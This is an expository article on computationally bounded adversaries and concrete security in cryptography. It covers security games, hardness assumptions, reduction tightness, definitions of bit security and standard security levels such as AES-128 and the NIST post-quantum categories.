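# Computationally bounded adversaries and concrete security estimates in cryptography

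## Why does cryptography assume an attacker with limited computing power?

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information secret and genuine when someone may try to read, alter or forge it. Its oldest tool is encryption, in which a sender uses a secret key to turn a message into a ciphertext, and a receiver with the right key turns the ciphertext back into the message. Almost all the encryption that protects bank transfers, web traffic and stored files would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers instead aim for a weaker guarantee, called computational security, that an attacker whose computing power stays below a stated limit will almost certainly fail.

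### Perfect secrecy and its price

A cipher can be secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In 1919 Gilbert Vernam patented such a cipher, now known as the one-time pad. The message is a string of bits, and the key is a random string of the same length. Each bit of the ciphertext is 0 where the message and key agree and 1 where they differ, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR). The message 1011 with the key 0110 gives 1101, and applying the key again restores 1011. An eavesdropper who sees only 1101 learns nothing about which four-bit message was sent, because every four-bit message encrypts to 1101 under exactly one of the sixteen equally likely keys. For example, 0000 does so under the key 1101, and 1111 under 0010.

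The mathematician Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has this property if the probabilities an eavesdropper would assign to the possible messages are the same after seeing the ciphertext as before, so more computing power does not help the eavesdropper. Shannon also proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which means the key must be at least as long as the message.

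Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* gives a short proof that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. If some message could never have produced a given ciphertext, an eavesdropper who saw that ciphertext could rule the message out, and secrecy would not be perfect. So each ciphertext must decrypt to every possible message, each under some key. Since a single key decrypts a ciphertext to only one message, there must be at least as many keys as messages. Using a pad twice does not avoid this requirement, because XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages.

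To send a gigabyte in perfect secrecy, two people must first share a gigabyte of random key over a route that nobody can tap. An embassy can use a courier, and Shannon thought perfect systems suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command. But a web browser connecting to an online shop for the first time has no such route for sharing a key.

Now suppose a 128-bit key encrypts a 1,000-bit message, and an eavesdropper decrypts the ciphertext under all 2^128 keys. This produces at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible messages, and usually only one of them will be sensible text. Shannon estimated that for simple substitution, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, an English message has essentially one solution after about 30 letters. From that point the ciphertext determines the message, and only the work needed to find it protects the sender.

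Simple substitution has 26! keys (about 4 × 10^26), and a machine testing one key every microsecond would need around six trillion years to try half of them. (Shannon rounded the number of keys down and got three trillion.) But the number of keys sets only an upper limit on the attacker's work, because there may be a faster method than trying every key. People solve these ciphers by hand as newspaper puzzles. They guess part of the key, such as that the most common letter stands for E, and check the guess before going on. Shannon calculated that if every test could rule out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough.

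Shannon described cipher design as a game. The designer picks a system, the attacker learns which one and picks a method of attack, and the score is the average work that method takes. The designer wants the system whose easiest attack takes the most work. Shannon wrote that resisting the standard attacks is not enough, and that "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily." To achieve this, he suggested building the cipher so that breaking it requires solving some problem already known to be laborious. He did not have exact definitions of "break" and "easily".

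### The security game

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave that account in the early 1980s, when they were graduate students at Berkeley. Rogaway (2004) recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that until then, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had tried to attack it and failed.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, raised two objections to defining a secure cipher as one from which nobody can recover the message. A function that is hard to undo on random inputs might be easy to undo on English sentences. It might also hide the message as a whole but still reveal some fact about it. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a university course handout, illustrates the second problem with a general whose message is either "attack" or "retreat". If one word is encoded as an odd number and the other as an even one, a cipher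 that leaks only whether the number is odd reveals which order the general sent.

The modern definition addresses both objections with a game between a referee, usually called the challenger, and an adversary, which is any algorithm that tries to break the system within stated limits on its resources. The chosen-plaintext attack version of the game works as follows.

1. The challenger draws a key at random and secretly flips a coin.
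2. The adversary may request encryptions, under that key, of any messages it likes.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length. (Encryption does not normally hide length.)
4. The challenger encrypts the first message if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The adversary may request more encryptions, even of the same two messages, and then guesses which of the two it was given.

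Because the adversary chooses the messages, a cipher that survives the game leaks no usable fact about a message, including facts nobody thought to list. If a ciphertext did leak such a fact, an adversary could win by submitting one message for which the fact holds and one for which it doesn't.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so an adversary's success is measured by its advantage, or how much better it does than guessing. *Formal Models for Cryptography* defines advantage as the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2, so the maximum is 1/2. Grenet, in *Lecture 1. Introduction*, doubles this distance so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An adversary that wins 55 percent of its games has an advantage of 0.05 by the first definition and 0.1 by Grenet's.

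The adversary always wins this game against a cipher that turns the same message into the same ciphertext every time. It requests an encryption of its first message and compares the result with the ciphertext from step 4. Encryption therefore has to be random, with many possible ciphertexts for each message. Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme of this kind. The receiver publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo n (no number multiplied by itself leaves remainder y when divided by n). To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x^2 modulo n. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends y·x^2 modulo n. Someone who knows the two primes can quickly tell squares from non-squares, but no one knows an efficient way to do it without them, provided the receiver chooses a y that passes a certain quick test that squares also pass.

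Their security proof is a reduction, which converts any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the underlying problem. Suppose an adversary trying to tell two 100-bit messages apart answers "first" on 60 percent of the encryptions of one and 50 percent of the encryptions of the other. Changing the first message into the second one bit at a time takes at most 100 steps, so at some step the frequency of that answer must fall by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit, so the adversary's answers depend very slightly on whether one particular number is a square. This dependence can be used to build an algorithm that recognizes squares a little better than chance. If no efficient algorithm can do that, no such efficient adversary can exist.

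### Polynomial time and negligible advantage

When keys are short, the game still needs a limit on the adversary's effort and a threshold above zero for its success. Grenet notes that an adversary with unbounded power always reaches the maximum advantage, since it can try every key. Even a very weak adversary can guess a key at random, which gives it an advantage above zero.

Goldwasser and Micali took their limits from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The limits depend on a security parameter λ, often the key length, which the designer can raise to make attacks harder. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of λ, such as λ^3. At λ = 128, λ^3 is about two million, and doubling λ multiplies it by eight. If λ is the key length, trying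 all keys takes 2^λ steps, which is about 3 × 10^38 at λ = 128 and doubles with each extra bit.

A function f(λ) is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, meaning that for every constant c, f(λ) < 1/λ^c for all sufficiently large λ. The chance of guessing a λ-bit key, 1/2^λ, is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. This definition suits polynomial-time adversaries because repeating an attack with a negligible chance of success polynomially many times still gives only a negligible chance of success.

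A scheme is secure in this sense if every polynomial-time adversary, even one that makes random choices, has negligible advantage. Goldwasser and Micali showed that such a scheme also has a more intuitive property called semantic security, which means that anything an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext could also be efficiently computed without it. They presented this as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy. To an eavesdropper with limited computing power, each message seems as likely after interception as before, even though the ciphertext may completely determine the message.

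This is asymptotic security, which describes what happens as keys grow without limit and does not apply to a cipher of fixed size. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare promoted an alternative, concrete security, which gives a numerical bound on the attacker's advantage for a given key size and amount of computing resources, without defining "efficient" or "negligible".

### What the definition restricts

Limiting the attacker's computing power gives a definition of security between perfect secrecy, which allows the attacker unlimited computing, and the older habit of trusting a cipher because the known attacks fail. The definition limits the attacker's resources but not their strategy, since it covers every algorithm that runs within the limit, including those nobody has invented yet. The handout leaves aside the philosophical question of whether a gifted human codebreaker is more than an algorithm,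 and notes that modern ciphers are complex enough that any attack has to be automated anyway.

Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows the design. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that the key is the only thing a system's users can hope to keep secret. Shannon made the same assumption. He called it pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to discover how their system works eventually.

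The definition also doesn't depend on who the attacker is or what they want. An intelligence agency, a thief and a student are equivalent if they have the same computing power. This is very helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a cipher, because an attacker's computing power is much easier to estimate than their intentions.

The game does fix what the attacker can observe and do, and a guarantee for one game may fail in another. Counter mode, a common way of using block ciphers, is secure in the game above if the underlying cipher is good. It is insecure if the adversary can also request decryptions of any ciphertext except the one it must identify. The adversary flips the last bit of that ciphertext, requests the decryption of the altered version, and gets back the original message with its last bit flipped, which reveals which message was encrypted. The one-time pad has the same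 weakness, because perfect secrecy does not prevent tampering. Neither game covers an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption while it encrypts.

### The problems behind today's keys

Four problems carry most of the weight in current practice.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a block cipher with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Each key defines a reversible mapping from 128-bit blocks to 128-bit blocks. An attacker who has a few blocks and their encryptions can search for the key exhaustively, trying one key after another until the outputs match. On average this means trying half of all the keys, and no published attack on the full cipher does much better. No proof shows that breaking AES is at least as hard as solving an older mathematical problem, so the evidence for its security is a quarter-century of failed attacks.

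RSA, a public-key system named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, lets anyone encrypt with a published key while only the owner can decrypt. The owner multiplies two large primes to get n and publishes n with an exponent s. The encryption of a message m is m^s modulo n. With n = 55 and s = 3, the message 7 becomes 343 modulo 55, which is 13. Anyone who can factor n (here 5 × 11) can decrypt the message, but no one knows a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes on an ordinary computer. Whether breaking RSA requires factoring is an open question. Michael Rabin proved that breaking the variant with exponent 2 does, at least when every number is a possible message. Suppose a machine can find square roots modulo 55. Squaring 18 gives 49 modulo 55. Given 49, the machine may return 7, another square root, and 18 − 7 = 11 is a factor of 55. Half the time it returns 18 or its negative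 instead, which doesn't reveal a factor, so one tries again with another number.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the points on a curve such as y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic modulo a prime, and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Modulo 17, repeatedly adding the point (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), (10, 6), (3, 1) and so on, with no visible order. Even the millionth term is quick to compute by repeated doubling. The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is to find how many copies of the starting point were added to reach a given later point. Most of today's key exchange and digital signatures depend on this problem being hard.

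The last problem, learning with errors (LWE), begins as school algebra. Here are four equations in two unknowns, modulo 17, in which each right-hand side may be off by one in either direction:

2a + 5b ≈ 3
7a + 3b ≈ 4
11a + 6b ≈ 12
a + 14b ≈ 12

Treating the first two equations as exact gives a = 8 and b = 11, which misses the third equation by 6 and the fourth by 3. The secret is a = 4 and b = 9, for which the true right-hand sides are 2, 4, 13 and 11. Ordinary elimination fails because it multiplies the small errors and adds them together until they hide the secret. Here a computer can test all 289 candidate pairs. With hundreds of unknowns and a modulus in the thousands, no one has found a practical method, even for a quantum computer, whereas a large enough quantum computer would solve both factoring and the elliptic-curve problem.

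LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The errors move a grid point slightly out of place, and the solver has to find its original position. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures, both use structured lattices, where the equations' coefficients follow a pattern, so a short list of numbers generates a large block of equations. This makes keys smaller and computation faster, but security then also depends on the assumption that the pattern does not help attackers.

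### P versus NP, and why its answer would not be enough

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. The obstacle is the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, but no one knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. If P equals NP, a fast method exists.

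Finding a cipher key is a problem of the same kind, because a guessed key is easy to check against some sample encryptions. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the right key, so an attacker can win the security game against every cipher that reuses a short key. Proving such a cipher secure without assumptions would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. This is why proofs of security for encryption, apart from those for the one-time pad and its relatives, start from a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no attacker within the budget can solve a particular problem.

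Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the start of December 2026, although AI systems had solved other famous problems that year. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the AI company Anthropic released a computer-checked proof in November that no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. This result is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it does not settle the original question. Experts disagree about how soon that will happen. The blog advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, while the theorist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

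A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that secure cryptography is possible. It would mean that every fast algorithm fails on *some* instances of certain problems. Keys come from a random generator, so cryptography needs problems that are hard on nearly all the instances the generator produces. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a public-key scheme on the knapsack problem, which is among the hardest in NP. Within a few years Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack that worked because the instances the scheme generated were easy.

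Cryptography also needs a way to generate hard puzzles together with their answers. One-way functions provide this. They are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on a random input, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Goldreich (2019) treats one-way functions as the basic form of the computational difficulty that cryptography uses. If they exist, then so do secret-key encryption and digital signatures, and P ≠ NP. No one has proved that P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. Public-key encryption seems to need more than a one-way function, because the key's owner must have a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the function easy to invert.

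Factoring and the elliptic-curve problem are not known to be among the hardest problems in NP, so both could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory "though not necessarily broken in practice". For example, an algorithm that needs λ^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but at λ = 128 it would take far longer than trying every key.

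## What does it mean for a system to have 128 bits of security?

A scheme can be asymptotically secure and still easy to break, which is more dangerous than the opposite case, where a polynomial-time attack is far too slow to use. Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2^(λ/10) steps, where λ is the key length in bits. The scheme is asymptotically secure because 2^(λ/10) eventually outgrows every polynomial, but with a 128-bit key the attack takes only about 7,000 steps, which a phone can finish almost instantly. An asymptotic proof shows that some key length is long enough, but a designer can't use it to determine how long the key must be.

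This went wrong in practice with the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which makes random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n, the product of two large primes, and outputting the last few bits of each result. An asymptotic theorem shows that, if factoring is hard, it is secure to output a number of bits proportional to log log n per squaring. For a 768-bit n, log2 log2 n is a little over 9, and some authors concluded that 9 bits were safe. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, put the same numbers into the best explicit versions of the theorem. One version guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time is below a huge negative number, and the other only against those whose running time is below 2 to a large negative power, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size.

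### Bounds for one particular key

In *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, first presented in 1994, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000) dropped asymptotics altogether. They studied CBC-MAC, a message authentication code (MAC) that banks were using. A MAC is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a shared key so that the receiver can detect forgeries. CBC-MAC encrypts the first block of the message, XORs the result into the second block, encrypts that, and so on, and the last output supplies the tag. The usual cipher was DES, an older standard with 64-bit blocks and 56-bit keys. Nobody had yet shown that using a good cipher was enough to make CBC-MAC a good MAC.

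Concrete security bounds for CBC-MAC use three quantities: the adversary's running time t, the number q of queries it makes to the system, and the largest advantage ε that any adversary can reach within those limits. The bounds treat t and q separately because a designer can often limit how many messages are sent under one key, but cannot limit how long an attacker's computers run. For messages of m blocks and a cipher with n-bit blocks, the advantage against CBC-MAC is provably at most the advantage against the cipher itself, with mq queries and about the same time, plus q²m²/2^(n−1). With DES and a million (2^20) messages of 8 kilobytes each, the added term is 1/8. This term comes from the chaining, so a better cipher with the same block size would not reduce it.

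*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) did the same for encryption and included a bound for counter mode. Counter mode encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with a block cipher and XORs each result with one block of the message. Let q be the total number of message blocks encrypted under one key.

The proof replaces the cipher in two steps. The first swaps it for a permutation drawn at random from all reversible mappings on n-bit blocks. An adversary that behaves differently after the swap has told the cipher apart from a random permutation, which a good block cipher should prevent. A(t, q) denotes the largest advantage any adversary can have at that task. The second step swaps the random permutation for a random function, which picks every output independently. A permutation never gives the same output for two different inputs, but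 a function may. Among q outputs there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the chance of any match is below q²/2^(n+1). Counter mode then XORs every message block with fresh random bits, which is a one-time pad, so the adversary's advantage is zero however long it runs.

The two swaps together change the attacker's probability of guessing the coin correctly by at most A(t, q) + q²/2^(n+1). The bound on the attacker's advantage against counter mode is twice that sum, because the reduction has only half the attacker's advantage. The reduction plays the challenger, flips the coin itself, and answers "cipher" if the attacker guesses the coin correctly. An attacker with advantage ε, on the scale from 0 to 1, is right with probability 1/2 + ε/2 against the cipher and exactly 1/2 against a random function, so the reduction distinguishes the two with advantage ε/2.

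For AES, n = 128. After 2^48 blocks, or about 4.5 petabytes, the term q²/2^(n+1) is 2^-33, and doubling it gives roughly one chance in four billion. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the term reaches 1/2 after 2^32 blocks, which is only 34 gigabytes. Doubling it gives a bound of 1, which provides no guarantee because the advantage can never exceed 1.

A real attack comes close to this bound. The adversary submits one message of 2^32 identical blocks and another of 2^32 random blocks. If the challenger encrypts the first, no two ciphertext blocks can match, because the cipher never repeats an output. If it encrypts the second, two blocks match with probability about 0.39. An adversary that looks for a match therefore has an advantage of about 0.39, with hardly any computation and no knowledge of the key.

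Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, turned matches between ciphertext blocks into a working attack, known as Sweet32. They attacked Triple DES (3DES) in encrypted web traffic and Blowfish in the tunnelling software OpenVPN, both in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. CBC XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. If two ciphertext blocks match, the inputs to the cipher matched too, so XORing the two preceding ciphertext blocks gives the XOR of the two message blocks. An attacker who already knows one of those message blocks can then compute the other.

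A malicious script in the victim's browser generated the traffic by repeatedly sending requests to a website, and the browser attached the same secret login token each time. The attack needed about 785 gigabytes of traffic, enough for a few hundred matches, and recovered a 16-byte token in 19 hours from OpenVPN and in 38 hours from 3DES. Nearly 90 percent of secure web servers still supported 3DES at the time, although only 1 or 2 percent of connections used it. Counter mode fails after the same number of blocks, but extracting the message from it takes considerably more work.

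Cryptographers had known about the weakness for years, but practitioners dismissed it because exploiting it requires some knowledge of the message and leaks only a few bits per gigabyte. Bhargavan and Leurent also quote an ISO standard that called it safe to encrypt up to 2^(n/2) blocks before changing the key, although the chance of a match has reached 0.39 by then. Changing the key after 2^(n/2−16) blocks, or half a megabyte for a 64-bit cipher, reduces the chance to about 2^-32 per key.

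### Reductions that lose security

In the first term of the counter-mode bound, going from the cipher to the encryption scheme loses only a factor of 2. Many reductions lose far more, such as Goldwasser and Micali's, which loses a factor of 100 on 100-bit messages. Such factors don't matter in polynomial-time theory, but anyone choosing a key length has to account for them.

A loss can occur even between two versions of the same security game. The game in Section 1 gives the adversary one pair of messages to tell apart. In a stricter version, every query is a pair, and a single coin decides whether the challenger always encrypts the first message or always the second. The two versions are equivalent up to polynomial factors, but an adversary with q queries may have up to q times as much advantage in the stricter one. Bellare, Desai and colleagues showed that no general proof can improve on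 this factor. After 2^30 queries, a bound of 2^-40 in the one-pair game becomes 2^-10 in the stricter game.

Suppose a reduction converts an attacker with running time t and success probability ε into a solver for a hard problem, with running time t′ and success probability ε′. If work is running time divided by success probability, then the tightness gap, as Koblitz and Menezes define it, is the solver's work divided by the attacker's, or (t′/ε′)/(t/ε). Cryptographers call a reduction tight if this gap is small. If the gap is 2^30 and solving the problem takes 2^128 work, every attack must take at least 2^98 work, since a faster one would give a solution in less than 2^128. So a 128-bit assumption yields a 98-bit guarantee, and an attack that takes between 2^98 and 2^128 work may or may not exist. A designer who wants a proof of 128 bits needs a problem that takes 2^158 work to solve, which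 requires longer keys and slower operations.

The security lost in a reduction sometimes corresponds to a real attack. In *Another look at tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012) examined MACs in a system with many users, where an attacker succeeds by forging a message from any one of them. The natural reduction to the single-user case loses a factor equal to the number of users, because it has to guess in advance which user the attacker will target. An attacker can collect every user's tag on the same message, then try keys one at a time, comparing each result with all the tags at once. With 2^30 users and 128-bit keys, this finds some user's key after about 2^98 trials.

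Other gaps may be harmless. Koblitz and Menezes point out that somebody may find a tighter proof, or that a tight proof may need only a slightly stronger assumption. There may also be a good informal argument that the loss has no practical effect. They complain that designers and standards bodies generally choose key sizes as if the proof were tight, without establishing which of these situations they are in. In one hash-based signature scheme, a factor in the gap that was thought to be 2^63 turned out to be about 2^416, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

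They don't treat tightness as an infallible guide either. When all users' elliptic-curve keys are on the same curve, there is a tight proof that finding at least one user's key is as hard as finding a particular user's key. No such proof is known when each user picks a different curve, but it would be odd to conclude from this that sharing a curve is safer.

Their earlier criticism of security proofs caused a quarrel. The Journal of Cryptology's *Editor's Note* (2007) placed their paper in a new category of "position papers" and reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. When Koblitz made the case to a wider mathematical audience, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk were among those who wrote letters in reply. The blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), which also answered Koblitz, records these letters.

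Goldreich (2006) gave the fullest answer in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He argues that attackers do what the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is least reliable where Koblitz and Menezes want to use it, for example to judge that a small change to a proven scheme is harmless. He holds that the only assumptions one can justify about an attacker concern computing power. In his view, a researcher who believes that a scheme is secure but cannot prove it should call its security a conjecture. He blames inadequate definitions of security for the systems that were broken despite a proof.

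The two sides are closer on loose reductions, though, than their tone suggests. Goldreich calls polynomial time a convenient convention that is inessential to the theory, and regrets that people often disregard the overhead of a reduction. His defence of proofs gives no reason to treat a 98-bit guarantee as a 128-bit one. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack.

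### From a bound to a number of bits

Bounds in t, q and ε are precise but hard to compare. Cryptographers usually reduce them to a single number, the smallest value of log2(t/ε) over all attacks. For an ideal cipher with a 128-bit key, log2(t/ε) is nearly the same however many keys the attacker tries. Trying one key takes one unit of time and succeeds with probability 2^-128, trying 2^40 keys succeeds with probability 2^-88, and trying all 2^128 keys always succeeds. In each case, t/ε is 2^128.

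Dividing by ε makes sense because an attacker who succeeds with probability ε needs about 1/ε attempts, on average, to succeed. This works when success means finding something, such as a key or a forged signature. In a distinguishing game, however, blind guessing already wins half the time, so it takes many rounds to tell a small advantage from luck, as when checking whether a coin is biased. Detecting an advantage of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. At ε = 0.001, that is about a million rounds instead of a thousand.

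Using t/ε for both kinds of game leads to a paradox about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. A generator with a 128-bit seed has 2^128 possible outputs. A simple test can check whether the bits at certain positions in the output contain an even number of ones. About half of the outputs will pass, but chance alone makes the number differ from half by around 2^64, the square root of 2^128. Some test of this kind therefore has an advantage of about 2^-64 and takes almost no time, so t/ε gives every such generator only 64 bits of security, even if finding the seed takes 2^128 steps. The rule t/ε² restores the 128 bits.

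But t/ε² is wrong for some adversaries. Suppose adversary X recognizes a pattern once in 2^20 rounds when the secret bit is 1, and never when it is 0. Adversary Y answers at random with a tiny bias toward the correct answer. Both have an advantage of 2^-20. Running X for about four million rounds determines the bit with 99 percent confidence, because seeing the pattern once proves the bit is 1. Reaching the same confidence with Y takes about six trillion rounds.

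In 2018, Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a definition that separates X from Y by letting the adversary answer "don't know". If the adversary gives an answer with probability α, and its answers are right with probability β, its advantage in a distinguishing game is about α(2β − 1)². Y always answers, and its advantage is 2^-40. X rarely answers but is always right when it does, so (2β − 1)² is 1 and its advantage is about 2^-21. When the adversary has to find a key instead, the definition gives αβ, the ordinary success probability. Micciancio and Walter derived both formulas from one measure of how much the adversary's answer reveals about the secret.

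In *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability* (2021), Watanabe and Yasunaga objected that this measure leaves the meaning of the resulting number unclear. In their definition, a system has λ bits of security if winning its game with probability 0.99 requires total computation of 2^λ. An outer adversary runs an inner one as often as needed and combines the answers. The number of runs depends on how much the inner adversary's answer probabilities differ between a secret bit of 0 and a secret bit of 1. Watanabe and Yasunaga measure this difference by the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, which for answer probabilities P and Q is −2 ln Σ√(P·Q), summed over the possible answers. The total computation is near t/ε² for an adversary like Y and near t/ε for one like X. Most of their results agree numerically with those of Micciancio and Walter.

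Bit security still has no standard definition. Lee found in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024) that both proposals exclude the usual forgery game for digital signatures. They also assign a finite number of bits to MACs that even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot break, and they can give different numbers for essentially the same game, depending on whether it is treated as finding or distinguishing. Lee instead measures how much work an adversary must do before an observer who sees only wins and losses can tell the adversary from a dummy that ignores everything the challenger sends. This work is about t/ε for finding a key, since a dummy almost never succeeds and a few wins are convincing. It rises to about t/ε² for guessing a coin flip, since a dummy is right half the time.

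The choice of definition affects how engineers implement lattice schemes. These schemes draw random errors from a bell-shaped distribution that computers can only approximate. Under the older rule, encryption seemed to need an approximation accurate to about 128 bits for 128-bit security, while 64 bits were enough for signatures. All three newer definitions remove this difference.

### Attacks that exist but that nobody can write down

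Every definition so far refers to the best attack among all possible algorithms, including algorithms nobody will ever find. This first becomes a problem with hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256 produces 256 bits. There are more possible messages than outputs, so at least two messages must have the same output, which cryptographers call a collision. A short program that prints two such messages therefore exists, and it runs almost instantly and always succeeds. The claim that no efficient algorithm finds collisions in SHA-256 is therefore false if read literally.

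When people call a hash function collision resistant, they mean that no human being knows an algorithm for finding collisions in it. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, asked how to express this mathematically. Cryptographers had traditionally pretended that the hash function was drawn at random from a large family, so that no single program could contain a collision for every member. But NIST did not draw the hash function SHA-1 at random. A conventional theorem states that if an attack on a protocol exists, then a collision-finding algorithm exists, but such an algorithm exists anyway, because some program has a collision written into it. Rogaway proposed that theorems instead give an explicit reduction, which is a procedure for turning an attack on the protocol into a collision-finding algorithm. Anyone who *knows* how to break the protocol then also knows how to find a collision,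 so nobody can break the protocol as long as nobody can find collisions.

*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) showed that the problem extends to ciphers and public keys. The standard definitions count an attack's running time and the length of its program, but not the work of writing the program. Martin Hellman published a way to exploit this in 1980. The attacker picks one block of plaintext and a starting key, encrypts the block, uses the result as the next key, and repeats this trillions of times, storing only the first and last keys of the chain. The attacker builds enough chains to cover nearly all 2^128 keys. On later seeing the block encrypted under an unknown key, the attacker continues the chain from that ciphertext until it reaches a stored last key, then replays the matching chain from its start to find the unknown key. Building the table takes about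 2^128 steps, but the finished table has only about 2^85 entries, and each search takes about 2^85 steps.

By the standard definition, there is an attack on AES-128 that takes far less than 2^128 time. Bernstein and Lange give strong evidence that such attacks also exist for RSA with 3,072-bit keys and for P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. The precomputation for P-256 would take about 2^170 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to find a single key without it. An earlier draft, *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2012), concluded that the published conjectures about the strength of real ciphers were false for any reasonable choice of constants. These results don't endanger anyone's AES key. They show a flaw in the definition, which covers algorithms that, as Bernstein and Lange put it, no attacker can carry out. Counting precomputation or the hardware that holds the table when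 measuring an attack would exclude some of these algorithms.

Many theorists accept non-uniform attackers, which may come with helpful advice for each key size, however hard that advice is to find. They argue that security against a stronger adversary is a stronger result. Koblitz and Menezes reply that a security theorem's assumption becomes stronger too. It requires that no attack with advice can solve the underlying problem, and decades of failed attempts to find practical attacks are no evidence for that.

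Their main example is Bellare's 2006 proof for NMAC, a MAC built from a hash function and closely related to the widely used HMAC. The reduction relied on a pair of messages that exists but that nobody can find. But Bellare estimated the strength of the underlying hash function by considering only attacks that guess the key. For messages of up to 2^20 blocks, this suggested that NMAC was secure for about 2^60 queries with SHA-1 and 2^44 with MD5, an older hash function. Because the proof allows attackers to use advice, the estimate must allow it too. The advice could be a single input on which one bit of the hash function's output is unusually likely to be 1. Attacks of this kind reduce the guarantee to at most 2^30 queries with SHA-1 and 2^22 with MD5. These lower figures limit what the proof establishes and don't describe attacks on NMAC. Bellare answered by email that any concrete framework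 "is inherently non-uniform" and that he had expected readers to know this. His answer defends the theorem, but the original query limits were based on a different set of attackers from the one in the proof.

### The standard levels

In everyday use, "128 bits of security" means that the best known attack takes about as much computation as trying 2^128 keys. Standards classify systems into four levels on this basis.

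| Bits of security | Block cipher | Elliptic-curve key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 3DES with three keys | 224 bits | 2,048 bits |
| 128 | AES-128 | 256 bits | 3,072 bits |
| 192 | AES-192 | 384 bits | 7,680 bits |
| 256 | AES-256 | 512 bits or more | 15,360 bits |

Elliptic-curve keys are twice as long as the security level because the number of steps in the best known attack is about the square root of the number of points on the curve. RSA keys have to grow much faster because the known factoring methods are far faster than exhaustive search. A 256-bit hash function offers only 128 bits of security against collisions, since two outputs are likely to match after about 2^128 hashes. Security levels describe computing work and do not include limits on how much data a key can safely encrypt. 3DES has 112 bits of security against key search, but the Sweet32 attack still recovered login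 tokens from it in less than two days.

When NIST asked for post-quantum proposals in 2016, it avoided ranking them by bits, because nobody could say with much confidence what an attack on a future quantum computer would cost. It defined five categories by comparison with familiar problems:

- Category 1: finding an AES-128 key
- Category 2: finding a collision in SHA-256
- Category 3: finding an AES-192 key
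- Category 4: finding a collision in SHA-384, which has 384-bit outputs
- Category 5: finding an AES-256 key

A scheme belongs to a category if every attack on it needs at least about as many resources as solving the category's reference problem, by every measure NIST considers relevant in practice. Quantum computers help more with key search than with finding collisions, so NIST ranks SHA-256 collision search above AES-128 key search, and SHA-384 collision search above AES-192 key search. The key-exchange standard ML-KEM comes in three sizes, for categories 1, 3 and 5, and the signature standard ML-DSA comes in three sizes, for categories 2, 3 and 5.

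## In what units should the cost of an attack be counted?

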